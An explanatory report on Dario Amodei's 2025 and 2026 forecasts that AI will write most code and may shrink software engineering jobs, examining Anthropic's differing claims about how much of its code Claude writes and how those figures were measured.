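# Dario Amodei's warnings about software jobs and Anthropic's claims that Claude writes its code (early 2026)

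## Background: software work, Claude Code and Amodei's forecasts of 2025

In January 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI system Claude, made two claims about software work that drew attention well beyond the industry. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding product, Claude Code, wrote that AI now produced "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, though a company spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*. In the same weeks he warned that software engineering could be among the first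 professions to lose jobs to AI.

Amodei had been making similar forecasts since March 2025. To follow the argument over his claims, a reader needs to know what he said that year, what Anthropic's coding tool does, and how much of a software engineer's job is writing code.

### Amodei, Anthropic and Claude Code

Amodei, a physicist by background, worked as a research scientist at Google Brain and then as vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic early the next year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they left because they had come to believe in the scaling hypothesis and thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking its consequences seriously enough. The hypothesis holds that a fairly simple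 AI system gets better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when it is trained with more computation and more data.

Amodei's forecasts about jobs rest on the scaling hypothesis. If the trend held, he told the Council, models would within two to four years match Nobel laureates in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely on a computer. He put his confidence at 70% or 80%, and conceded that he might be "high on my own supply".

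Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. It sells access to Claude, a family of large language models, by subscription and through an interface that other firms build into their own products. Businesses are its main customers. Cherny told Nolan that Anthropic builds consumer products but that "the focus is enterprise."

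Earlier AI coding tools mostly made suggestions. GitHub Copilot, announced in 2021, completed the code a programmer was typing. Chatbots could write longer passages, but the programmer still had to paste them into the project, run them, see what broke and ask for a correction.

Claude Code began as an experiment by one engineer, Cherny, who joined Anthropic in September 2024, according to Gergely Orosz's profile of the team for the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer (which also appears as The Pixel Pioneers' *How Claude Code is built*, 2025). He was assigned to prototype whatever might come next. In a talk to start-up founders, he recalled a sense of "product overhang", meaning that the models could already do far more than the available tools allowed (Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, 2026). Within a month he had a small program that ran in a terminal, the plain text window where programmers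 type commands, and used Claude to write and modify code. Colleagues tried it, and "it just immediately took off", he told Nolan.

Anthropic released Claude Code to outsiders on 24 February 2025, the date of Willison's (2025) post about the launch, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. It was a limited research preview, released alongside a new model, and general release followed in May. According to Anthropic's launch post, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the tool could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, use other command-line tools, and commit its changes (save them to the project's recorded history).

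The ability to run code made the biggest difference. If an engineer describes a fault in a login page, for example, Claude Code finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries another fix, repeating this until the tests pass or the engineer steps in. An AI system that works this way, over many steps and with little human input, is called a coding agent. Anthropic said that in early testing Claude Code needed only a single pass to finish tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more, though it did not explain in the post how it measured this.

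The agent's work typically ends in a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that someone reviews before it joins the main codebase. Code that has been reviewed and added is called merged code. When programmers used autocompletion, they shared the typing with a program almost line by line. An agent can write every line of a pull request, even when a person chose the task, rejected the first two attempts and approved the third. A company can therefore report a code share (the percentage of its code that AI wrote) close to 100% and still employ many engineers.

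### The parts of a software engineer's job

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes coding as a small part of developers' work. It says developers analyse what users need, design each piece of a system and plan how the pieces fit together. They also document the system, recommend upgrades, and keep it working through testing and maintenance. Writing code "is not their primary responsibility". The Bureau assigns that task largely to a separate occupation, computer programmers, but notes that some developers write code themselves. By its count, the United States had about 1.7 million software developer jobs in 2024.

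Surveys of working developers show coding to be more central to the job, but still far from all of it. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 developers at Microsoft about how they spend their week and identified sixteen activities. These include coding new features, designing systems, debugging, writing tests, reviewing colleagues' pull requests, writing documentation, doing security and compliance work, answering customer support tickets, mentoring new hires and attending meetings. They then asked developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each activity in the past week. Coding took about 11% of the time, slightly less than meetings and communication at 12%. Debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. In their ideal week, the developers would spend about 20% of their time coding.

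These numbers are rough because only 484 of the 6,000 people invited completed the survey, all of them at one company, and they reported their own hours during a period when Microsoft was putting heavy emphasis on security. The share of time spent coding also depends heavily on how coding is defined. *Time Warp* counts debugging, refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and test-writing as separate activities. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reviews such research and finds agreement that active coding fills a minority of the week, but cites one study in which the figure passes 60% once debugging and refactoring count as coding. The developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) spent 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

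In a 40-hour week, then, an engineer who handed all the writing of code to AI would give up between four and twelve hours. A coding agent can take on more than that, because it also debugs and runs tests. In *Developers' Experience*, writing code, debugging and running tests together make up about 53% of the week, and participants used AI most for these tasks. The rest of the work is harder to hand over. It includes finding out what a customer wants, choosing a design, agreeing on it with other teams and taking responsibility for the result. End-to-end software engineering covers all of this work, from deciding what to build to maintaining it years later. A forecast that AI will write 90% of the code is therefore much weaker than a forecast that AI will do the whole job. Amodei made both forecasts in 2025, but gave dates only for the first.

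### What Amodei forecast in 2025

On 10 March 2025 Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Amodei whether he expected AI to let everyone do more or to leave everyone sitting on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix, and used programming as his example because AI was progressing fastest there. He said the world was "not far" from AI writing 90% of the code and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes practically all of it.

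Most people who quote the forecast leave out Amodei's next point, that programmers would still have to specify what the software is for and the conditions it must work under, settle the overall design, make the new code fit with other people's code, and judge whether the design is secure. He argued that while AI remains bad at these "small pieces", people become more productive, because each of them can direct far more code than before. He mentioned comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain by specialising in what they do relatively best, even alongside someone or something better at most tasks.

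He did not expect this to last. "Eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems," he said, and AI would then be able to do everything people can, in programming and every other industry. Froman asked whether the message was that "you're all useless". Amodei rejected that answer as nihilistic. He said he had no solution, but was convinced that people would have to think differently about usefulness.

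In Amodei's argument, programmers benefit at first but may not later. He gave dates only for the share of code that AI would write, and said that AI would "eventually" take over the remaining islands of human work.

Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the islands passage, but the caption under Amodei's photograph had him saying that AI would be writing all code within a year, when he had said only that it "may". Fore also took the forecast to cover all the code anyone produces, a natural reading, since Amodei had not said whose code he meant. The same week, Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, estimated that AI might write only 20% to 30% of code. He also drew the opposite lesson for employment, arguing that a company whose programmers produce more wins market share and can then offer more products.

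Amodei saw programming as a preview of other office work. He told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the podcast Cheeky Pint that code was "maybe an early indicator, like a premonition of what's going to happen everywhere else". He thought progress in other fields followed the same curve but more slowly, partly because engineers are unusually quick to adopt new tools.

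In May 2025 Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in technology, finance, law, consulting and similar fields, and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Businesses were then using AI mainly to help people do their work, but he expected a shift towards having AI do the work instead in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios described a possible sequence in which managers stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the remaining staff with AI. People looking for a first job would then be the first to suffer, well before any wave of layoffs.

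Amodei presented both figures as possibilities, and the interview includes no calculation behind either. He acknowledged the awkwardness of warning against the product he sells. He said AI's producers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and he wanted governments to start preparing.

By September the six months were up, and the 90% forecast had not come true across the industry, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* pointed out. Amodei now measured it against his own company, saying that month that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He complained that people thought the forecast had failed only "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

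He went further in October at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. He told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams, you know, not uniformly." Several outlets reported the first statement without the second. A typical headline was The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025).

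Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It put the average at roughly 50% of merged lines, with only a minority of teams near 90%. The figure would be closer to 90% if it counted all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Redwood's 50% is an informed estimate, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. But Amodei had already conceded that the company-wide average was below 90% when he said "not uniformly", and Redwood was probably right that his forecast had missed, on the usual meaning of "writing the code". However, he said again in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the forecast had come true at Anthropic, according to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

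Amodei was reassuring about jobs in the Dreamforce conversation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, because each one has more leverage. He also said that Anthropic's teams had become roughly ten times as productive. Redwood doubted this and guessed that their productivity had less than doubled. CX Today's *Dreamforce 2025* quotes him as saying that engineers could edit what the AI produced, write the hardest 10% themselves or supervise a group of AI models.

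The islands argument can reconcile this with Amodei's interview five months earlier, in which he said that half of all junior office jobs might disappear. At Dreamforce he was describing a company where the islands were still left to engineers, while the May forecast looked up to five years ahead, when AI might have taken over many of them. The two statements also cover different workers, since a firm can keep as many engineers as before and still hire few beginners. In March 2025 Amodei had not said when the good stage would end, but at Davos ten months later he said that AI might be doing most or all of an engineer's job within a year.

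## What Anthropic said about how much code Claude writes

At Davos, Amodei also said that some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and now edited what Claude produced. Between January and November 2026, his colleagues gave figures ranging from 70% to 100% for Claude's share of the company's code. Most of these figures cover different code or are based on different rules for deciding who wrote a line, so they conflict less than they seem to.

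### The claims, January to November 2026

Cherny made the largest claim, in a January reply on X to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He said Claude had written 100% of his code for more than two months, adding, "I don't even make small edits by hand." He said he had shipped 22 pull requests the previous day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. He put the figure for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%".

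When Nolan covered the post for Fortune on 29 January, an Anthropic spokesperson gave lower figures of 70% to 90% across the company and about 90% for Claude Code, the product Cherny runs. These are hard to reconcile with "pretty much 100%". The Claude Code team had used the tool longest, so if its share was about 90%, the whole company's was probably no higher. Cherny's figure for his own work is credible because he knew what he had typed himself, but his figure for everyone else was probably an impression.

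On 3 February Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic Labs, told an audience at the Cisco AI Summit that "Claude is now writing Claude". His exact claim, in ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, was narrower: "for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing". That leaves out some products, as well as code that isn't part of any product, such as the programs Anthropic's researchers use to train models and run experiments. "Claude writing Claude" is also loose, because Claude writes the software around the model, while the model itself consists of billions of numbers that training sets automatically.

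Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said on the podcast Invest Like the Best in May that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of the company's code, according to TechSpot.

In June, the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research group, released the first figure with a published definition. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's preview launch in February 2025.

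News outlets put different figures in their headlines about the same document. The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, while Stan's (2026) was *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. The institute measured the 80% figure. It also mentioned the 90% figure in a footnote, as an estimate by Anthropic's leaders that covered more kinds of code.

In the autumn Anthropic included the figure in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put it at 90% of Claude's own code. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), Anthropic specified in an amendment filed on 2 November that Claude had made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.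 US law makes companies liable to investors for material misstatements in such filings, so this number deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast or a post on X.

### How one month's work can give three answers

Anthropic's staff differed in what they counted as Claude's code and in which code they measured it against. Cherny, an enthusiastic user, gave 100% for his own code, the spokesperson gave 90% for one product, and the range of 70% to 90% covered the whole company. A company-wide average will normally be lower than the figure for the heaviest users because it includes people who use Claude less or whose work suits it less well.

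The share also depends on which code is counted. Claude can easily write throwaway scripts, such as those that convert a data file or plot experimental results, and these never go through review. In the June footnote, Anthropic explained that its leaders' estimate of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% covered only lines merged to production, the code that runs the company's live systems.

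The footnote also gave two reasons for thinking that 80% was too low. Anthropic's system for recording which lines Claude wrote misses some of them. Ordinary software also generates a good deal of code automatically, such as the long files that list every outside component a program depends on, and this code counts toward the other 20% even though no person wrote it.

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose a small team finishes a month with the following code, none of it typed by a person:

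| Code produced in the month | Lines |
|---|---|
| Merged, and recorded as Claude's | 8,000 |
| Merged, written by Claude but missing from the record | 500 |
| Merged, generated automatically by ordinary software | 1,500 |
| Scripts by Claude that the team ran and never merged | 5,000 |

Two managers and an engineer can truthfully report different figures for the same month. One manager counts only merged code, credits Claude only with the lines on record, and reports 8,000 lines out of 10,000, or 80%. The other counts everything the team produced, including scripts, credits Claude with all that it actually wrote, and reports 13,500 lines out of 15,000, or 90%. The engineer, who is on the team, leaves out the automatic files because nobody thinks of them as writing code, and says that Claude wrote 100%.

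Anthropic's real numbers may differ for somewhat different reasons, but the example shows that "more than 80%" and "90% or more" can both be right. It also shows that someone at the company could honestly say "effectively 100%" while its records showed a much lower share.

None of the three counts measures the engineers' work in directing Claude. Edited code is even harder to attribute. If Claude drafts a 30-line function and an engineer rewrites ten of the lines, two-thirds of the function would count as Claude's when measured by line, and all of it might when measured by pull request. Anthropic did not explain in the footnote how it counts such cases. They would not affect Cherny's own figure, since he said he made no edits by hand, but they could matter for the engineers Amodei described, whose job had become editing.

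Counting lines can also overstate Claude's contribution. Nolan reported Karpathy's finding that AI models tend to over-complicate code and leave unused pieces in it. If Claude needs two lines where an engineer would need one, then writing 80% of the lines means supplying only about 67% of what the program does, because Claude writes four lines for each one the engineer writes, and those four do the work of two. Gaps in Anthropic's records lower the figure while wordy code raises it, and Anthropic has not published enough to tell which effect is larger.

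### Scoring the March 2025 forecast

The latest deadline for Amodei's 90% forecast was 10 September 2025. He had not said whose code he meant, so the forecast has to be judged separately for Anthropic and for the software industry.

At Anthropic, Amodei's 90% forecast was badly wrong for 2025 but about right for 2026. Redwood Research estimated the share at about half of merged lines in the autumn of 2025. The spokesperson's range in January 2026 reached 90% only at its upper end, and the institute's measurement for May was still "more than 80%". The filing's figure for September 2026, a year after the deadline, is the first company-wide number above 90% that Anthropic has put in a formal document. It covers contributions to the codebase, which may not be the same measure as the institute's merged lines, but the two are close enough to show the trend. On the looser count that includes scripts,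 Anthropic probably passed 90% some months earlier. Krieger recalled that "people thought it was crazy" when Amodei made the forecast, according to ITPro.

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI might be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months. By March 2026, this was true of Cherny and, if Krieger was right, nearly true of most of Anthropic's products, but it was not true of the company as a whole.

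Amodei's prediction missed by much more for the industry as a whole. Google has published the clearest series of figures. The AI-generated share of its new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google was therefore at around half when Amodei's deadline passed. The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was counting new code that AI generated and engineers approved. That is fairly close to Anthropic's measure, which counts merged code, so the two companies' figures can be compared at least roughly. In the spring of 2026 they were not far apart.

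Microsoft's figure is older and vaguer. In April 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that software had written "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today", according to The Express Tribune's *AI now writes up to 30% of Microsoft’s code*. Repos, or repositories, are where a company stores its code. If Nadella meant everything in them, his estimate included decades of old code, and software's share of Microsoft's new code could have been well above 30%. TechSpot was still quoting the estimate in May 2026, though by then it was a poor guide to what Microsoft's engineers were doing.

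TechSpot also collected claims from smaller technology companies. Airbnb's chief executive put the share at 60%, DoorDash's at about two-thirds and Robinhood's at around half. Shopify's president said well over half, and Snap reported more than 65% of new code. Compass, a property brokerage, gave 30% to 40%, and the streaming service Fubo about 35%. Chime, a financial technology company, reported the highest number, saying its share of shipped code rose from 29% to 84% in four months. But Chime was counting "AI-assisted" development, which can include code that a person mostly wrote. Eight months after the deadline, none of these companies claimed 90%. They are probably ahead of the average firm, since a company with a low share has little reason to announce it.

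Surveys also cover developers at companies that don't publish their own figures. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, asked 1,149 technology professionals about their work in 2025. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). A 2026 survey by JetBrains, another maker of programming tools, found that AI generated 47% of new code, according to *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). In that survey, 90% of developers used coding agents every week, so regular use of an agent clearly doesn't mean that it writes nearly all the code. Both surveys rely on developers' guesses about their own work, and Sonar's wording would include code that a person wrote with a lot of help from AI.

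A study in the journal Science examined code on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored and shared, rather than relying on self-reports. It found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions in the United States and a smaller share in other countries, as Nolan reported in January 2026. The figure covers only one programming language. It also describes an earlier period than the publication date suggests, because a journal article takes months to write and review, and coding agents spread quickly in those months. The figure is certainly too low for late 2026, but it still helps in judging the forecast because it suggests how far most programmers had to go.

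Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. But the forecast of 90% by September 2025 was still wrong, because Google was at about half and the share was 42% in a survey covering that year, even with assisted code included. A year later, the best estimates for programmers in general were still around half, well above the 20% to 30% that IBM's Arvind Krishna had suggested in March 2025, so his estimate now looks wrong too.

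In January 2026, Cherny wrote that most of the industry would see numbers like Anthropic's "in the coming months", though some companies would take longer. Google has come close, but going by the JetBrains figure, most of the industry had not done so by October.

### Checks on the code Claude writes

In his February talk, Krieger said Anthropic could let Claude write nearly all its code because it had built "all the right scaffolds around it to let us trust it". Of these, he described Claude's code reviews in the most detail. When he submits a pull request, Claude lists security vulnerabilities and suggests how to restructure the code or approach the problem differently. According to ITPro, he said Anthropic had trained and prompted Claude to be a "super tough grader".

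By June an automated Claude reviewer was checking proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they could merge. Anthropic tested it on old changes that had caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. That is a real gain, because skilled engineers had already missed these bugs, but about two-thirds would still have reached users. A model that misinterprets a task when writing code may also misinterpret it in the same way when reviewing that code. A test on past bugs, many of them written by people, would not fully expose this weakness.

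People at Anthropic still review code but have trouble keeping up, and the company called human review a new bottleneck. It expected that once Claude's code was as good as people's, they would stop writing code and only review it. Reviewers under this pressure may be tempted to approve code that merely looks right. Black Duck, a software security company, calls this the "illusion of correctness" and lists it as a key risk of AI-generated code, according to ITPro.

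The risk is considerable, because a lot of the code AI models write is insecure. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that their code passed its security checks 56% of the time, with little sign of improvement. Veracode sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and careful review might catch many of the flaws it found. But a company that raised the share of its code written by AI to 90% without checks like those Krieger described would take on a lot of insecure code.

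### What a code share does not measure

Two companies can report the same share of AI-written code and have code of very different quality. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and that it reached rough parity only around the middle of 2026. Cherny's two months of letting Claude write all his code began in late 2025, so his 100% figure showed that he found the code good enough to use, but not necessarily as good as an engineer's.

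The share also leaves out the effort people put in to get acceptable code. In the months when Pichai was announcing 75%, Google employees were sharing memes about how the company's AI wrote bad code and made their jobs harder, according to 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*. Memes are weak evidence about a workforce of that size. But the 75% figure and the complaints can easily both be true, because a line that an engineer approves after four frustrating attempts counts the same as one that was right the first time.

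A high share of code written by Claude does not prove that people write less code than they used to. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Claude's true share was somewhat higher than 80%, and some of the remainder was generated automatically, so Anthropic's engineers probably did type less than before. One employee had not written any code for about five months. But Anthropic has not published the number of lines people typed, which would be needed to establish this for the whole company.

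More code also doesn't mean proportionally more useful software. If Claude writes a feature and later replaces it, both versions can count toward its lines of code, even though the customer gets only one feature. Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold rise was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and gave a similar warning in its November filing, but TecStudio still used "productivity" in its headline.

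Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. At such a firm, the share of code written by AI would rise as soon as the agents arrived, whether or not customers received software sooner.

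The share of code that Claude writes does not show how much of the work it leads. In September 2026, when Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, the company published a review of its research and development on new AI models. Claude could lead about 26% of the tasks, with people only supervising and giving high-level direction, according to Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building*. The two percentages do not cover exactly the same work, because the review included research tasks as well as ordinary programming. In February, Claude could lead none of these tasks, although Krieger said then that it was writing effectively all the code for most of Anthropic's products.

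## Amodei's case that software jobs could shrink

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI writing 90% of a company's code is "worlds apart" from the company needing 90% fewer engineers, and that people had repeatedly misunderstood his forecasts. In the transcript, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he describes several stages in between. A model first writes 90% of the code, then all of it. Next it does 90% of an engineer's whole job, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos, and then all of that job. Even then, he said, engineers would not be out of work, because they could take on higher-level tasks such as managing the models. Later still, demand for engineers would fall by 90%, "which I think will happen".

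He gave no date for that fall. He explained why he expects it in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January. He also discussed his reasons on a panel at Davos on 20 January and, in the same weeks, in interviews with Ross Douthat of the New York Times and the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath.

### How engineers could gain first and lose later

In the essay, Amodei uses farming as his model. Early machines such as better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, but farmers still gained because they could do more of the work that remained. Amodei attributes this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper, which can increase total use of it. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything. By his figures, 90% of Americans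 lived on farms 250 years ago, and the share is now in the low single digits.

By the same arithmetic, AI could help software engineers for some time and then quickly eliminate many of their jobs. If AI does 90% of the work, an engineer who does the other 10% can finish ten times as many projects. Suppose cheaper software leads customers to buy ten times as much of it, but no more than that. At 90%, the industry needs as many engineers as before. At 95% it needs half as many, and at 99% only a tenth, which would be the 90% fall that Amodei described to Patel. Someone can therefore expect hiring to hold up for now and still expect a collapse later. This example is invented and assumes that the human part of each project takes as long as before. Real demand could also grow by far more or far less than tenfold.

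Amodei made a similar calculation for Kamath, in the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). He said a person who does only 5% of a task becomes 20 times more productive, but "at some point you get to 99%, and then it becomes harder." He had already used the Jevons paradox in January, describing it as a stage that comes to an end. When he mentioned it again in May, Fortune (2026) described him as shifting from a story about jobs disappearing to one about jobs multiplying.

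Amodei told Douthat that a model would first do part of a software engineer's job, making the engineer more productive, according to Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, a transcript of the interview. Later it would do everything engineers used to do, and they would "take a step up" to supervise it. He compared this to centaur chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team. For 15 or 20 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he said, a person checking a program's moves could beat any person or program playing alone. Then the programs became so good that human help no longer gave them an advantage. Today a grandmaster who steers one of the best engines weakens it, according to *Software's Centaur Era* (2026), an essay on the same comparison.

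Amodei thinks software is already in its centaur phase, in which an engineer and an AI working together outperform either alone. He said that during this phase "if anything the demand for software engineers may go up". But he worried that the phase "may be very brief" and that AI would then do the work without the engineer.

Amodei did not say how brief software's centaur phase would be. Axios, in *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026), took him to mean perhaps only a few years. The centaur phase in chess lasted well over a decade, but it is little guide to software, where Amodei expects a shorter one only because AI is now improving so much faster.

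Chess is also a simpler case because its rules define winning before the game starts, whereas customers often find out what they need software to do only after trying a version that does something else. Amodei allowed for this when he told Kamath that people might still handle design, work out what users need and manage teams of AI models. He did not estimate how many people would be employed to do this work.

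*Software's Centaur Era* argues that software jobs will disappear only if people have nothing left to contribute, which would be an extreme outcome. This is a good reply to predictions that the profession will end, but a weaker one to Amodei's prediction that it will shrink. In the example above, half the jobs disappear even though people still do 5% of the work.

### What he forecast at Davos and what the headlines said

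Amodei did not mention jobs in his most quoted forecast from these weeks, which was about what AI could do. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked whether he still expected AI to match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He described how models that write code could speed up the building of better models. "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away," he said, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. That would be between July 2026 and January 2027. A model that did most of the job would still leave some of it to people.

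When Minton Beddoes asked about jobs later in the session, Amodei kept to his 2025 estimate that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He agreed that AI had not affected the labour market when he first gave that estimate, but he now thought "maybe we're starting to see just a little beginnings of it" in software. He could also foresee Anthropic needing fewer people, first at the junior level and then at the intermediate level. Three months earlier, he had told the Dreamforce audience that a company needs as many engineers as before when Claude writes 90% of the code. His emphasis had changed, but he did not contradict himself, because at Davos he was talking about the future.

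He also said the job losses could take up to five years, even though AI might be better than people at everything in one or two, because companies need time to adopt new technology. For example, he told Patel that a start-up can adopt Claude Code at once, but a large firm has to get approval from its lawyers and its security and compliance staff, justify the cost to its leaders and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

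Amodei's dates for software were less settled than the Davos forecast suggests. In the essay he wrote that models may "soon" do the entire task of a software engineer. He told Patel in mid-February that AI would manage end-to-end coding in "one or two years", and told Kamath that AI would take over coding first and the wider job of software engineering "will take longer". The Davos forecast of six to twelve months was the shortest estimate he gave in these weeks. Across all four statements, his estimates for the same achievement ranged from the summer of 2026 to early 2028.

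Much of the coverage dropped Amodei's hedges and turned a forecast about AI's abilities into one about employment. Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, wrote that Amodei believed engineers "may soon be an extinct species". A Fortune (2026) roundup of views from Davos had him saying that they were six to twelve months "from being obsolete". IBTimes UK made a similar claim in its headline, *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*. Finviz added "I Don't Write Any Code Anymore" to the headline of *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*, as though Amodei were describing himself, but he was quoting engineers who work for him.

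Coverage of Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was similar in February. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) had a headline that software engineers "could go extinct this year", but opened with the idea that the job title could be gone by the end of 2026. That is a milder claim, because a company can rename its engineers without dismissing any of them.

Amodei had tried to prevent this confusion in a footnote to the essay, where he called writing all the code and doing an engineer's job end to end "very different things". He listed testing, installation, managing cloud computing and improving products among the tasks that go beyond writing code.

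### Why software might go first

Amodei told Douthat that six months earlier he would have expected AI to disrupt other junior office work, such as data entry, document review for law firms and the analysis that financial companies give to first-year staff, before it disrupted software. He still thought those jobs were changing fast, but said "software might go even faster".

Amodei's explanation was mainly about developers themselves. They are used to rapid technological change, adopt new tools quickly and are socially close to the people who build AI, so they hear about each advance early. People in banks, manufacturers and customer service departments are less closely connected to those who build AI. He did not think the models were "inherently better at code".

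He gave Patel a different reason, saying he was most confident about tasks whose results can be verified. Code is a good example because a computer can run it and check whether it passes its tests. A company can train a model on thousands of such problems without a person grading each answer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same point alongside Amodei at Davos, and contrasted code and mathematics with the natural sciences, where checking a prediction may take an experiment. Patel suggested that a codebase also helps because it records much of what a new employee would otherwise spend months learning. Amodei agreed that a model can learn this by reading the code.

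Which explanation is right matters for the rest of his argument. If software is ahead only because programmers adopt tools quickly, then law, finance and consulting should follow once their firms catch up, and engineers who lose their jobs will find the same thing happening in other fields. If it is ahead because code is easy to check and comes with a written record, other office work could hold out for longer and give displaced engineers somewhere to go. Amodei thinks that models already apply skills learned on verifiable tasks to tasks that are not verifiable. But he told Patel that he had a little doubt about the long run, and that it concerned work that is hard to verify.

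Patel said that software engineering also includes work that can't be verified by running a test, such as writing a long memo about where a product should go. Amodei answered that this was the company's work, not the software engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents. His definition is narrower than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics', which includes working out what users need. This makes the Davos forecast easier to fulfil, because AI could do everything Amodei counts as software engineering and still leave a good part of what the Bureau counts.

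### Why he expects this to differ from earlier automation

Amodei accepts that people moved to factories and later to offices when farm work disappeared, but he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path. He rejects the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out, which some critics had accused him of.

One reason is speed. Amodei wrote that in two years, models had gone from struggling to finish a single line of code to writing nearly all the code for some people. Farmers and their children had decades to adjust, but he expects office workers to have a few years at most. He wrote that speed alone "does not mean labor markets and employment won't eventually recover", only that the transition would be unusually painful.

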